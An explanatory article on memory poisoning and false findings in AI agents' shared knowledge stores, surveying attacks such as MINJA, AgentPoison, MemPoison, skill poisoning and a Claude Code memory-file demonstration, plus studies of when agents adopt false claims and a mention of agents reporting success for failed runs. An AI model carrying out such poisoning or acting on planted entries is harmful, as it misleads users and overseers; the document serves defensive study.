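# False findings in the shared knowledge bases of AI agents: recall, verification, confidence caps and human review

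## How agents store and reuse past findings

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search, code execution or a database. By default, it retains nothing from one task to the next, because the model's weights stay fixed and the text of the earlier session is gone. Many developers therefore give their agents a catalogue, a store of findings that agents write to during one task and read from in later ones. Each stored finding is an entry. Recall means retrieving entries and placing them in the agent's context, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next step. Several agents or users often share one catalogue. Sharing is the main reason to have a catalogue, but it also means that a single false entry can mislead every agent that reads it.

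Reusing past findings seems to help. GitHub (2026) compared its coding agent with and without a shared memory, and developers accepted 90% of the agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it didn't. These are a company's figures for its own product, but they suggest that removing recall entirely would make agents less useful.

For example, an agent reviewing a change to a web application might notice that text typed by a visitor goes directly into a database query, which is a well-known security flaw. Before reporting it, the agent searches its catalogue and finds the entry "function S cleans this input, so the flaw cannot be exploited". The agent marks the change as safe, but the code contains no function S. When an agent's conclusion comes to depend on a recalled claim, as it does here, this is called adoption.

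### From observation to context

The entry about S began when an earlier agent working on the same code saw what looked like a cleaning function, or a mention of one, and a sentence about it was added to the catalogue.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four events that trigger a write to an agent's memory. The agent's context may contain an explicit command to remember something. The developer may have given it standing instructions to save whatever seems useful. The system may compress a long session into a summary when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Except when an explicit command dictates the entry, what gets stored depends on the model's judgement.

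Agents store summaries of their findings, and summaries lose detail. An agent may read some code and conclude that "S seems to clean this input, at least on this branch", but the stored version can easily become "function S cleans this input". Further compression may make the problem worse. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that when a system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may rank higher in later searches and appear more authoritative than the original.

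The system then saves the text and indexes it so that later searches can find it. Ideally, it also records the entry's provenance, which covers where the entry came from, who or what wrote it, and what has changed since. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems, and they note that agents retrieve entries without verifying their origin.

When another agent takes up a related task weeks later, the system turns the task, or a question about it, into a search query and pastes the text of the closest matches into the context, next to the user's request and the code under review. A language model reads all of this as one sequence. Unless the designer adds a label, nothing distinguishes a sentence that an agent stored last month from one that a tool just returned.

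Lin and colleagues divide an entry's life into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing and forgetting. Forgetting is difficult because deleting the visible entry may leave its content in a summary, a search index or another agent's copy, any of which can bring it back.

### What a similarity score measures

Agents usually find the closest matches by embedding similarity. An embedding model converts text into a long list of numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The model is trained to place texts with related meanings near one another. For example, "the login page times out" and "users cannot sign in" end up close together although they share almost no words.

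The system computes such a list for every entry when it stores it, and another for the query when a task begins. It then compares them, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as the texts become less related. The system ranks the entries by this score and returns the top few.

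That formula uses only two texts, and ignores the entry's date, its author and the current state of the code. A high score therefore means only that the entry is about the same thing as the query. The entry about S scores well because it concerns this input and this flaw. A true entry about a neighbouring part of the program would score lower and might never reach the agent.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of two stored statements, "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". A question about the port retrieves both, and their similarity scores give no basis for choosing between them. Across 98 labelled pairs of statements, those that contradicted a stored fact had an average similarity to it of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for those that only reworded it. This is because changing 8000 to 8080 alters a single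 item, while rewording alters most of the sentence. No similarity cut-off could identify the rewordings with a precision above 67%.

The difference between 0.812 and 0.800 is too small to rely on, since it comes from a few dozen pairs and one embedding model, and Yadav develops a memory product meant to solve this problem. But the argument only requires contradictions to score about the same, not higher, and similar scores are unsurprising given how the score works.

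### Catalogues in real products

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates failures in online services. It extracts the symptoms, root cause, successful steps and dead ends from each troubleshooting session and automatically retrieves these notes in later sessions, according to Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview*. The whole team shares the memory. People can browse the notes, but the agent uses them "whether you review them or not".

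A later description, Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, adds that the agent writes its notes 30 minutes after a conversation goes quiet. When a server fails, the agent looks first at past sessions on that server. It also maintains an overview file of about 2,000 characters, which the system loads at the start of every conversation. A false line in that file would therefore reach the agent every time, without a search. But each note links back to the conversation that produced it, so a person who doubts a note can trace it.

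How much a recalled incident influences a diagnosis depends on when the agent brings it in. In a worked example in Microsoft's *Root Cause Analysis*, a web service returns errors. The agent rules out a recent deployment, finds the database running at 98% of its capacity, traces the load to a missing index and recommends adding one. It mentions only afterwards that a similar fix worked three weeks earlier. The diagnosis rests on live evidence, and the memory only supports it. An agent that starts with the old incident could end up looking for evidence that fits it. The stakes also depend on the agent's run mode. According to Microsoft, the agent either proposes a fix or, in autonomous mode, resolves the incident itself without a person approving its steps.

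Entries in GitHub's Copilot Memory, by contrast, carry citations. In GitHub's example, a code-review agent notices that a version number must match in three places and stores that fact with the three file names and line numbers and a reason for remembering it. When a new session starts, the system loads the most recent entries for that codebase without a similarity search, and the agent's prompt includes an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on an entry. A finding about S would have to cite a line where S appears.

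That check matters because GitHub lets its agents store facts from proposed changes that developers later closed without merging. S could easily have come from a function that someone wrote in an abandoned draft. The system deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, though successful use may restart that period. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Pro+ plans get the memory unless they turn it off, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

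Mozilla.ai's open-source project cq is a more ambitious design, intended as a catalogue that agents from different companies could share. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, compares it to Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, with agents as both authors and readers. Each entry has a summary of what happened, a fuller explanation and a recommended action. In Wilson's sample entry, a payment service reports success even when it has refused a request, and the recommended action is to check the reply for an error message. Findings start in a local store and need human approval to move up to an organisation's store and then to a public one. Much of this is still planned. When Mozilla.ai launched a hosted version, *cq exchange*, outsiders could read the public store but not add to it.

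The cq project scores relevance and reliability separately, which a similarity score alone cannot do. According to its technical reference, *Schema*, relevance depends on overlapping topic tags and on matches in programming language, framework and pattern. Confidence starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 with each confirmation and falls by 0.15 each time someone flags the entry as stale, incorrect or a duplicate. Five confirmations therefore take a new entry to the maximum of 1.0. But a confirmation request contains only the entry's identifier, not evidence for it, so five agents that each trusted the entry without checking it could raise it to that maximum.

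Other designers let confidence in a finding fade over time. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a group of security-testing agents that keep notes on each type of software weakness. Confidence in the notes falls over 90 days and rises when they are confirmed. Mubit, a commercial memory service, gives each entry separate signals for its relevance to the query, its general reliability and whether it is still current, according to its documentation page *Trust, confidence, and staleness*.

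### Poisoned, stale, mistaken, injected

The sentence about S could have a number of different histories, and a defence that works against one may do little against another.

A poisoned entry is a false or misleading entry that someone planted on purpose. The sentence would be one if an attacker had got it into the catalogue so that the flaw would survive review. The attacker may have worded it to look ordinary, so an odd style or an implausible claim is an unreliable warning sign.

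Suppose instead that S existed in March and did clean the input, and that a developer removed it in June. The entry is then stale, meaning that it was true when an agent wrote it but no longer is, though its provenance may be impeccable. A stale entry can also mislead a model that has the correction in front of it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 74 questions about facts that had changed. Each model received four numbered statements, always including the newest version of the fact, and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

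Both are small models, and the larger one did much better, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest current systems. The test's "updates" were also invented, so that the newest statement credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd while the outdated one named Beaumarchais, the real author. The models may have favoured the old answer partly because of what they learned in training. Still, *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure across 400 scenarios, in which a model can recognise that a memory is outdated without applying the updated belief.

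An agent can record a false finding by honest mistake, without an attacker or a change in the code. The earlier agent read a comment in which a programmer planned to write S, concluded that the function was already written, and recorded that as a finding. The entry was never true, so a rule that retires old facts when new ones arrive would not catch it.

An injected instruction is a command hidden in material that the agent reads while working, such as a comment in the code under review telling the agent to approve the change. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The command makes no claim about S or anything else, and Dash and colleagues stress that it must be in the context each time to have an effect. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write. An injected instruction can also cause memory poisoning by telling the agent to save something, and the poisoned entry then outlasts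 the document that carried the command.

All four differ from poisoned training data, where an attacker plants false material in the text from which a model learns. If enough web pages described S as a reliable cleaning function, a future model might repeat the claim even without a catalogue. The falsehood would then be in the model's weights, where no one could read, date or delete it as a separate entry. A catalogue entry is text stored outside the model, so people can inspect and remove it, but it remains when a better model replaces the current one.

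### Four defences

Designers can switch recall off in autonomous modes, so that stored claims don't influence actions no one is there to approve. They can add a verification pass, a separate step that tests a recalled finding against evidence other than the entry itself (here, a search of the code for S), and can make it adversarial by having it try to refute the finding. They can set a confidence cap, an upper limit on the confidence an agent may report or act on, based on how thoroughly the finding has been checked. They can also have people review the entries and approve, correct or delete them.

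## How false findings enter a catalogue

How well each of these defences works depends partly on how the false entry got in. Some false entries get in without an attacker. An attacker who can edit the catalogue's files can add one without an agent's help. Far more people can publish a web page, but that works only if an agent reads the page, stores the claim and retrieves it at the right moment.

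### Text that an agent reads

PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, targeted language models that search a collection of documents before they answer. Wang, Chen and Yang recount in *MemPoison* (2026) that a small number of specially written documents could control the model's answers. Deleting those documents would end such an attack unless an agent had already copied a false claim from them into its catalogue.

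Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack in which the attacker only needs to be able to email the victim. They consider an office assistant that watches its user's inbox and saves information from each message as it arrives. In their example, the attacker sends an email giving a false new address for a colleague. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agents, about 98% of the planted claims entered memory, and they later affected the agent's behaviour at an average rate of about 60%. The first figure is high because, as Torres and colleagues note, such agents tend to keep something from every interaction.

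Dash and colleagues trace the problem to nine weaknesses. Two are in the language model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or one source from another. Two more are in the developer's prompts. Standing instructions to save useful material often have no clear limits, and summary prompts lack an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

The other five are in the surrounding software. Nothing checks an entry between the decision to write it and its storage. All sources share one context, and an outsider who supplies enough text can trigger the compression step while the false claim is still in that context. Agents that write their own procedures save them without inspection. Some then treat every run that finishes without an error as proof that the procedure works, including any harmful step.

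Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases in which an agent comes across planted text during an ordinary task, such as reading email or running a script. After the task, a language model checks the agent's memory for the planted claim. In a later session, the user asks a related question, and the researchers check whether the agent has adopted the claim, meaning that its response reflects it.

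The benchmark covers six classes of attack. An explicit command is an order to save something, and a conditional command takes effect once the user gives an everyday reply such as "yes". Repetition makes a claim look important enough to be kept during compression. A false fact only has to resemble useful knowledge. For example, a manual might wrongly state that function S cleans its input. A false precedent is an invented record of a past success. A poisoned procedure starts as a task with a harmful step, which the agent then writes into its own instructions.

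The researchers ran these attacks on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In the table, "adopted" is the share of stored claims that affected the later session.

| Attack | What triggers the write | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: adopted | Hermes: stored | Hermes: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | The command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
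| Repetition | Compression | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plain false fact | Standing instruction to save | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | Standing instruction to save | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Poisoned procedure | A completed task | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that succeed from start to finish, which averages about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and compresses its notes once they reach 2,200 characters. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it, whereas Hermes puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session. The overview file in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent resembles Hermes in this respect.

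The gap is widest for plain false facts, at about 27% for Hermes and 0.5% for OpenClaw. Such facts are the closest match to the entries in a catalogue of findings. But saving freely and recalling automatically also make a memory useful over long tasks, so a designer who copies OpenClaw's caution probably gives up some of that usefulness.

MPBench used a single model. For email, chat and web tasks, it put the planted text in a block labelled with an instruction to distrust it, which may have made those attacks harder than they would be in practice. Dash and colleagues also left out memories that several users share.

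Existing filters for injected instructions catch only some poisoned entries. Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks that contain some kind of command or obvious repetition, but only 43% of those that look like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 62%. Another filter, PIGuard, caught 38% of attacks before retraining and 48% after.

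This isn't surprising, because a plain false statement contains no command for a filter to detect. The sentence "function S cleans this input" doesn't show whether S exists, so the filter would have to check the code.

False findings can also enter through tool results, a less obvious route because the agent seems to have observed the results itself. An attacker who controls a file, database record or monitoring feed also controls part of what the tool returns. An entry based on that result can have accurate provenance, with the right tool and date, and still be false.

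### Questions to a shared agent

When several people use one agent with one memory, an attacker may need only an account to corrupt that memory. MINJA, an attack from 2025, uses a series of ordinary-looking requests to get the agent to write the misleading record itself. Its developers reported that over 95% of their injections succeeded and that the attack then produced the wrong answer more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

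Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, checked whether those figures hold under more realistic conditions. They tested a hospital agent whose memory all the staff share, using 50 variants of an attack meant to make it answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B, roughly in line with the original results.

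When the memory started with six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack's success rate fell to under 7% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama. For GPT-4o-mini, the correct entries resembled the question more closely, so the agent retrieved them instead of the poisoned ones. Llama still accepted almost every poisoned entry, but its answers followed the correct examples. When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, the success rate rose again, to 38% and 27% respectively. So a poisoned entry that is harmless now may become harmful if someone changes a retrieval setting.

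The test involved one pair of patients and two small, older models, and the agent ranked entries by similarity of spelling rather than by the embeddings that most systems use. Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital with millions of records. That seems right for patients who already have correct entries. But a new patient has none, and neither does software that no agent has examined before, so no other entry about them can rank above the first one.

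### Write access

AgentPoison, published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. The agent retrieves the planted records only when a question contains a particular trigger phrase. Torres and colleagues consider direct write access impractical for most attackers, but software running on a developer's own computer may well have it.

Cisco demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up an unfamiliar project and approved installing the software the project depended on. That software then overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of such files into its system prompt, the basic instructions the model follows. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended putting the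 key directly in the shared source code and gave no warning. The changes survived a restart. One of the researchers later wrote about the finding, under the name MemoryTrap, in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also said that it treats the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. This position has some merit, because an attacker who can run code on a computer could steal the key without touching the agent's memory. But changing the memory makes the attack last longer and harder to notice, since the bad advice keeps coming from an assistant that the developer trusts. The fix gives the memory files less authority over the model, but programs running under the user's account can still change them.

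### Stores that select what they keep

The early attacks were mostly designed for memories that store text unchanged. Many newer systems use a language model to pick out the important facts and rewrite them before storing them. Wang and colleagues tested three such systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) with personal, medical and financial agents, each starting with 2,000 ordinary entries.

Rewriting is a fairly good defence against attacks that weren't designed for it. AgentPoison succeeded 43% to 72% of the time when the memory stored text unchanged, but at most 2% of the time with LangMem or Mem0. MINJA's success rate never exceeded 14% with those two. The extraction step often dropped the trigger phrase, reworded it or filed it separately from the false claim. A-Mem gave less protection, and AgentPoison's success rate still reached 31% against its personal agent.

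MemPoison, the attack that Wang and colleagues designed to survive rewriting, succeeded between 77% and 95% of the time across all three systems, with a single planted entry. Adding correct entries did little to stop it. Even with 7,000 ordinary entries in the memory, the poisoned one came first in over 95% of the searches that contained the trigger phrase. Correct entries made more difference in the hospital results because they were about the same patient as the poisoned entry and competed with it, whereas little else in the memory resembles MemPoison's trigger phrase. The attack works only if that phrase turns up again later, in a user's question or in a document that the agent reads. When the researchers planted false claims without the phrase, the systems stored nearly all of them but retrieved none in response to the test questions.

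The choice of model also matters, especially when the model itself decides what to save. In a test on Hermes, the attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 and Kimi-k2.5, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. But it succeeded 88% of the time with Opus 4.6 when a separate memory system decided what to store and the model only answered questions. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. It seems, though, that a model that would refuse to save a dubious claim may act on a similar one once it's in memory.

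### Records that become skills

Some agents write procedures, known as skills, from records of completed tasks. A false skill can do more damage than a false statement, because the agent carries out its steps.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied SkillClaw, a system that pools sessions from many users and has a language model extract skills from them, in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. Their attacker was an ordinary contributor who couldn't see other people's records or edit the skills. When three records in a batch of 30 were poisoned, the harmful behaviour appeared in the resulting skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). The behaviours included sending credentials to an outsider and disabling security checks, though the researchers used harmless stand-ins and measured only what the skill contained. They also switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks.

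The number of records that agreed seems to have mattered more than their share of the batch. In a smaller set of trials, one poisoned record in a batch of 30 succeeded 5 times out of 25, and two succeeded 21 times. Three in a batch of 100 still succeeded 22 times out of 25. A system that learns from experience is meant to ignore one-off events and keep repeated ones, so a few matching records can be enough to establish a false finding.

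A skill's provenance doesn't show whether it was poisoned, because the victim's own system wrote it. Chen and colleagues suggest counting the independent contributors who support it. A trial rule that required at least three users blocked all 25 poisoned skills that came from a single source, but an attacker with several accounts might get around it. Chen and colleagues also raise a risk they didn't measure. Once agents start following a poisoned skill, their own records will repeat the behaviour and look like independent confirmation.

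Turning a record into a skill can also hide the attack. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for malicious content before and after the conversion. It flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX derived from them. With a second system, Anything2Skill, detection fell from 100% to 44.4%. After the original records were deleted, 80% of the attacks persisted. The experiments used a single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, for every task, including judging, so a stronger judge might catch more. Even so, someone who sees only the finished skill has much less evidence of an attack than someone who checks the records it came from.

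Other researchers have had trouble getting these attacks to work. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) retested the methods from both papers, and only 3 of 36 attempts put the complete harmful behaviour into a skill. A system called Trace2Skill rejected all nine of their attempts at Chen and colleagues' attack, though Chen and colleagues had reported success in 61.5% of 600 trials on that system. Nine attempts is a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues were introducing a rival attack, but the gap is so large that it's hard to treat either figure as typical.

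Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that needs no false records. The attacker chooses which genuine successes the system learns from and adds notes about why they succeeded. The system then applies a step that was right for those tasks to others where it's wrong. They report a success rate of 95.71%. Few outsiders could choose and annotate the records this way, so the attack may be hard to carry out. But it exposes a gap in verification, because someone could check every record, find them all correct and still end up with a false general rule.

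### Errors that nobody planted

An agent can also overgeneralise in the same way on its own. It may see S clean the input correctly on one form and record that S cleans all input. It may also misjudge its own work. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes a service that learns skills from execution records, lists among its threats an agent that reports success for a failed run. Storing a finding can also introduce errors, for instance by turning a tentative remark into a firm fact.

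Wang and colleagues found some evidence that merging memories can introduce errors while testing whether an entry they had planted in an agent's memory would last. They ran harmless conversations through the agent while its memory system merged and summarised entries. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 93% after 10 rounds of conversation and 81% after 40. When the system updated entries instead of merging them, accuracy fell only from 94% to 92%, so the extra conversation alone doesn't explain the larger drop. The researchers attribute it to summaries that blended similar details or added unsupported ones. Over the same 40 rounds of merging, the attack's success rate fell only from 96% to 92%, so the agent lost true information faster than it lost the planted claim.

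This was a side result from one experimental set-up, and we can't infer from it how many entries in a working catalogue are wrong. But an operator who looks only for attackers would miss this kind of error.

### Attacks in practice

There is less evidence of people using these techniques outside research, and the best of it concerns advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable statements in the memories of AI assistants. The companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. Ready-made tools let website owners add such buttons easily.

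Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The targets were personal assistants, so a successful attempt would generally mislead one user rather than everyone who shares a catalogue. But the request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a rule that lets only the user add memories wouldn't stop it.

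*Learning by Doing* cites a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, about one in 630. But the study counted skills that people had published, and it doesn't show that anyone had poisoned the records an agent learns from.

Demonstrations by security researchers are easier to find than real attacks. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, memory poisoning has worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The demonstrations show that these products were vulnerable at the time, but not that criminals were exploiting them. Still, the known cases probably understate how often memory is poisoned, because someone who gets a slightly biased recommendation has little reason to inspect the assistant's memory.

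## When an agent believes a false finding

An agent can read a false entry and reject it. The agent reviewing the web application might retrieve the entry "function S cleans this input", search the code, find no such function and report the flaw. It has retrieved the entry but not adopted it, because its conclusion doesn't depend on the claim.

An agent can retrieve a false entry without acting on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, measures retrieval and action separately. With the Letta memory system, agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the poisoned entry every time but did what the attacker wanted only 15% of the time. For agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna, the figures were 72% and 46%. Retrieval rates alone would therefore have made the GLM agents look more vulnerable, although they did what the attacker wanted less often. The researchers changed both the agent's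 model and the model inside the memory system, so the difference may not come from the agent's judgement alone.

An agent may repeat a false claim in order to correct it, so measuring adoption requires a rule about what counts. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) counts an answer as wrong only if it states the error, relies on it or necessarily assumes it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) uses a test that suits agents that act, checking whether the agent's strategy depends on a claim found only in the poisoned text.

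### What the agent can check

Park and colleagues studied agents that look for security flaws and try to exploit them. Their agent could search 8,651 write-ups of how people solved earlier security problems. The researchers added write-ups that each contained a false claim, usually about something outside the code in front of the agent, such as how a database or a browser behaves. Each of these took 30 to 60 minutes to write. People wrote this collection, not agents, but the agent's position is much the same as with a catalogue, because it has to decide whether to act on a plausible finding from someone else's work.

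The researchers tested the agent on 11 practice challenges from Dreamhack, a training site whose problems have few write-ups in English, and on 11 real vulnerabilities. Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and some were repeated with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In some tests the researchers gave the agent the poisoned write-up, so that seeing it didn't depend on a successful search. In others the agent had to find the write-up itself and could use its tools.

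When the poisoned write-up was the only source on its subject, every model adopted the false claim in every challenge tried (five for Claude and nine for each of the other two). The false claims changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote. Some agents dismissed a real flaw, which is the harm the entry about S would cause. Others pursued an attack that couldn't work, or had the right idea but carried it out wrongly.

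When other evidence was available, both Claude models rejected some claims, and only the older one adopted others. When the attack failed in the full system, the agent had often read the poisoned write-up and rejected it.

Park and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Verification Boundary. Let c be a claim, F the files and other material that the agent can inspect, and K the knowledge that the model gained in training. The claim's level L is then:

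L(c; F, K) = 1 if F is enough to confirm or refute c

L(c; F, K) = 2 if F is not enough, but K allows a reliable judgement of whether c is plausible

L(c; F, K) = 3 otherwise

In the reported results, agents almost never adopted a claim that the files could refute, and almost always adopted one that neither the files nor the model's knowledge could settle. When only the model's knowledge could settle a claim, whether agents adopted it depended on the model.

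A claim's level can change with the setting. "Function S cleans this input" is at level 1 for an agent that can search the whole codebase, but at level 3 for an agent that sees only one file of a private codebase and cannot check the rest. Something similar happened in one of the Dreamhack challenges with a false claim about how the SQLite database keeps its log. All the models adopted the claim when they saw no competing information, but the agent in the full system found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it.

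The contrast was clearest among the real vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 adopted none of the false claims about three famous ones, in Jenkins, Log4j and Spring, even though the Jenkins claim, that an invented function called sanitizeArgs() made the input safe, closely resembled the entry about S. But it adopted all the false claims about seven vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended, in products including SharePoint, OpenSSL and Oracle's E-Business Suite. An earlier model had adopted the false claim about the remaining vulnerability, a recent one in the database Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific knowledge of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs.

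The samples are small, with one false claim for each vulnerability. Park and colleagues report adoption as a percentage without giving the number of runs, so a figure of 100% may rest on very few attempts.

The explanation is also partly circular, because the researchers assigned the levels partly from the adoption they had observed. They placed the Redis claim at level 2 after the newer model rejected it. The theory can hardly fail under that rule, since an adopted claim goes to level 3 and its level then explains why the agent adopted it. Assigning the levels before running the agent would be a fairer test. This objection doesn't affect the contrast between old and new vulnerabilities, which doesn't depend on the levels.

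It's also unclear how many of the level 3 claims were impossible to check. None of the agents tried to find out which version was running or tested how the software behaved. Park and colleagues accept that agents able to do this might refute some of these claims. In the five challenges where the researchers tried it, a prompt alone, telling the agent to separate what it could verify from what it couldn't, brought adoption close to zero.

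### One source and a direct question

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tested a false finding almost identical to the entry about S. Their agents answered questions about software by querying a knowledge graph, a database that records functions and the calls between them. The graph was in production use and had about 42 million nodes. An attacker would need write access to it, which shared database credentials often provide.

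The researchers added three functions to the graph, including an input-cleaning function that didn't exist in the code. Before the change, the agent said it couldn't confirm that anything cleaned the input. Afterwards, it concluded that the risk of an attack through the database query appeared to be mitigated. In a follow-up, the agent could also see the team's work records, which didn't mention the new function. It kept its conclusion, reasoning that "not all code changes are tracked in work items".

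In the main test, the researchers asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly whether the flaw was mitigated, running each model 30 times. The models accepted the false claim in 269 of the 270 runs, and the other run timed out. They accepted a second false finding, about the latest version of a software package, in all 270 runs.

The scoring slightly favored the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats in six of its 30 runs, but the researchers counted these runs as acceptance because the model still concluded that the flaw seemed to be mitigated. If those six runs are not counted as acceptance, the model's acceptance rate is 80%, while the other eight models stay at 100%.

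The wording of the question mattered much more. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues note that models tended to hedge when answering this open question, so the lower figures don't mean the models had spotted the fake. An agent that has to approve or block a change probably faces a task closer to the direct question, because it must reach a verdict.

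Acceptance also depended on the content of the false finding. Models accepted crude fakes with suspicious names 0% of the time and competent ones 100% of the time. They mostly rejected entries that recommended obviously insecure code (0% to 20% acceptance) because their own knowledge was enough, in Park and colleagues' terms, to recognise it as bad practice whatever the graph contained. When the researchers changed the details of an existing function instead of inventing one, acceptance was at least 97%, even when the agent could also see the earlier version. The edit looked routine because software records change all the time.

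In the main test, the agents could consult only the graph. When they could also search the code, their acceptance of the graph's false claim fell to between 0% and 25%. This is consistent with the idea that whether an agent adopts a claim depends on what it can check.

Whether a model accepts a false claim can depend on how the data reaches it. GPT-5.1 never accepted the claim when the researchers pasted the data into the user's message, but always did when the same data came back from a tool it had called. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted the claim almost every time either way. So a developer who tests a model by pasting false entries into a prompt could wrongly conclude that it will also reject them when they come from a tool.

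This effect doesn't seem to hold for every kind of task. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave six other models wrong information. The models adopted a wrong calculation 40% of the time when it came from a code-running tool, but only 2% when it came from the user. They adopted wrong search results at almost the same rate from the tool (75%) and the user (77%). A recalled entry is more like a search result than a calculation, so pasting entries into the prompt instead of returning them through a tool may not protect an agent much. The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested a catalogue that agents had written themselves.

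### Imitating past work

Many agents store whole records of earlier tasks and use them as examples. A bad record may show a poor way of doing the job without containing any false statement that an agent could check. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, which they call experience-following. This is useful when the stored work was good, but it also means that an agent copies mistakes most closely when a record looks most relevant.

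Xiong and colleagues ran three agents through long series of tasks under different rules for what to store. One agent answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
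| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new, although no attacker was involved. The hospital agent got only 13% of its tasks right under that rule, so most of the records it added were wrong. The network agent's results hardly changed. Selecting good records helped a lot in the other two tasks, but the best rule needs the correct answer to every task, which few working systems have. (The researchers used it to stand in for a human reviewer.)

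To test whether stored mistakes caused the damage, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored output with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. When it stored everything, or everything a language model had approved, the gap between the two versions grew as the run continued. The agent was copying errors, storing the results and copying those in turn, which the researchers call error propagation. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, though experience-following also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

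An error can outlast the entry it came from. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent follows a faulty rule and stores a record of the task. The system later derives the same rule from that record, even if the original rule has been deleted.

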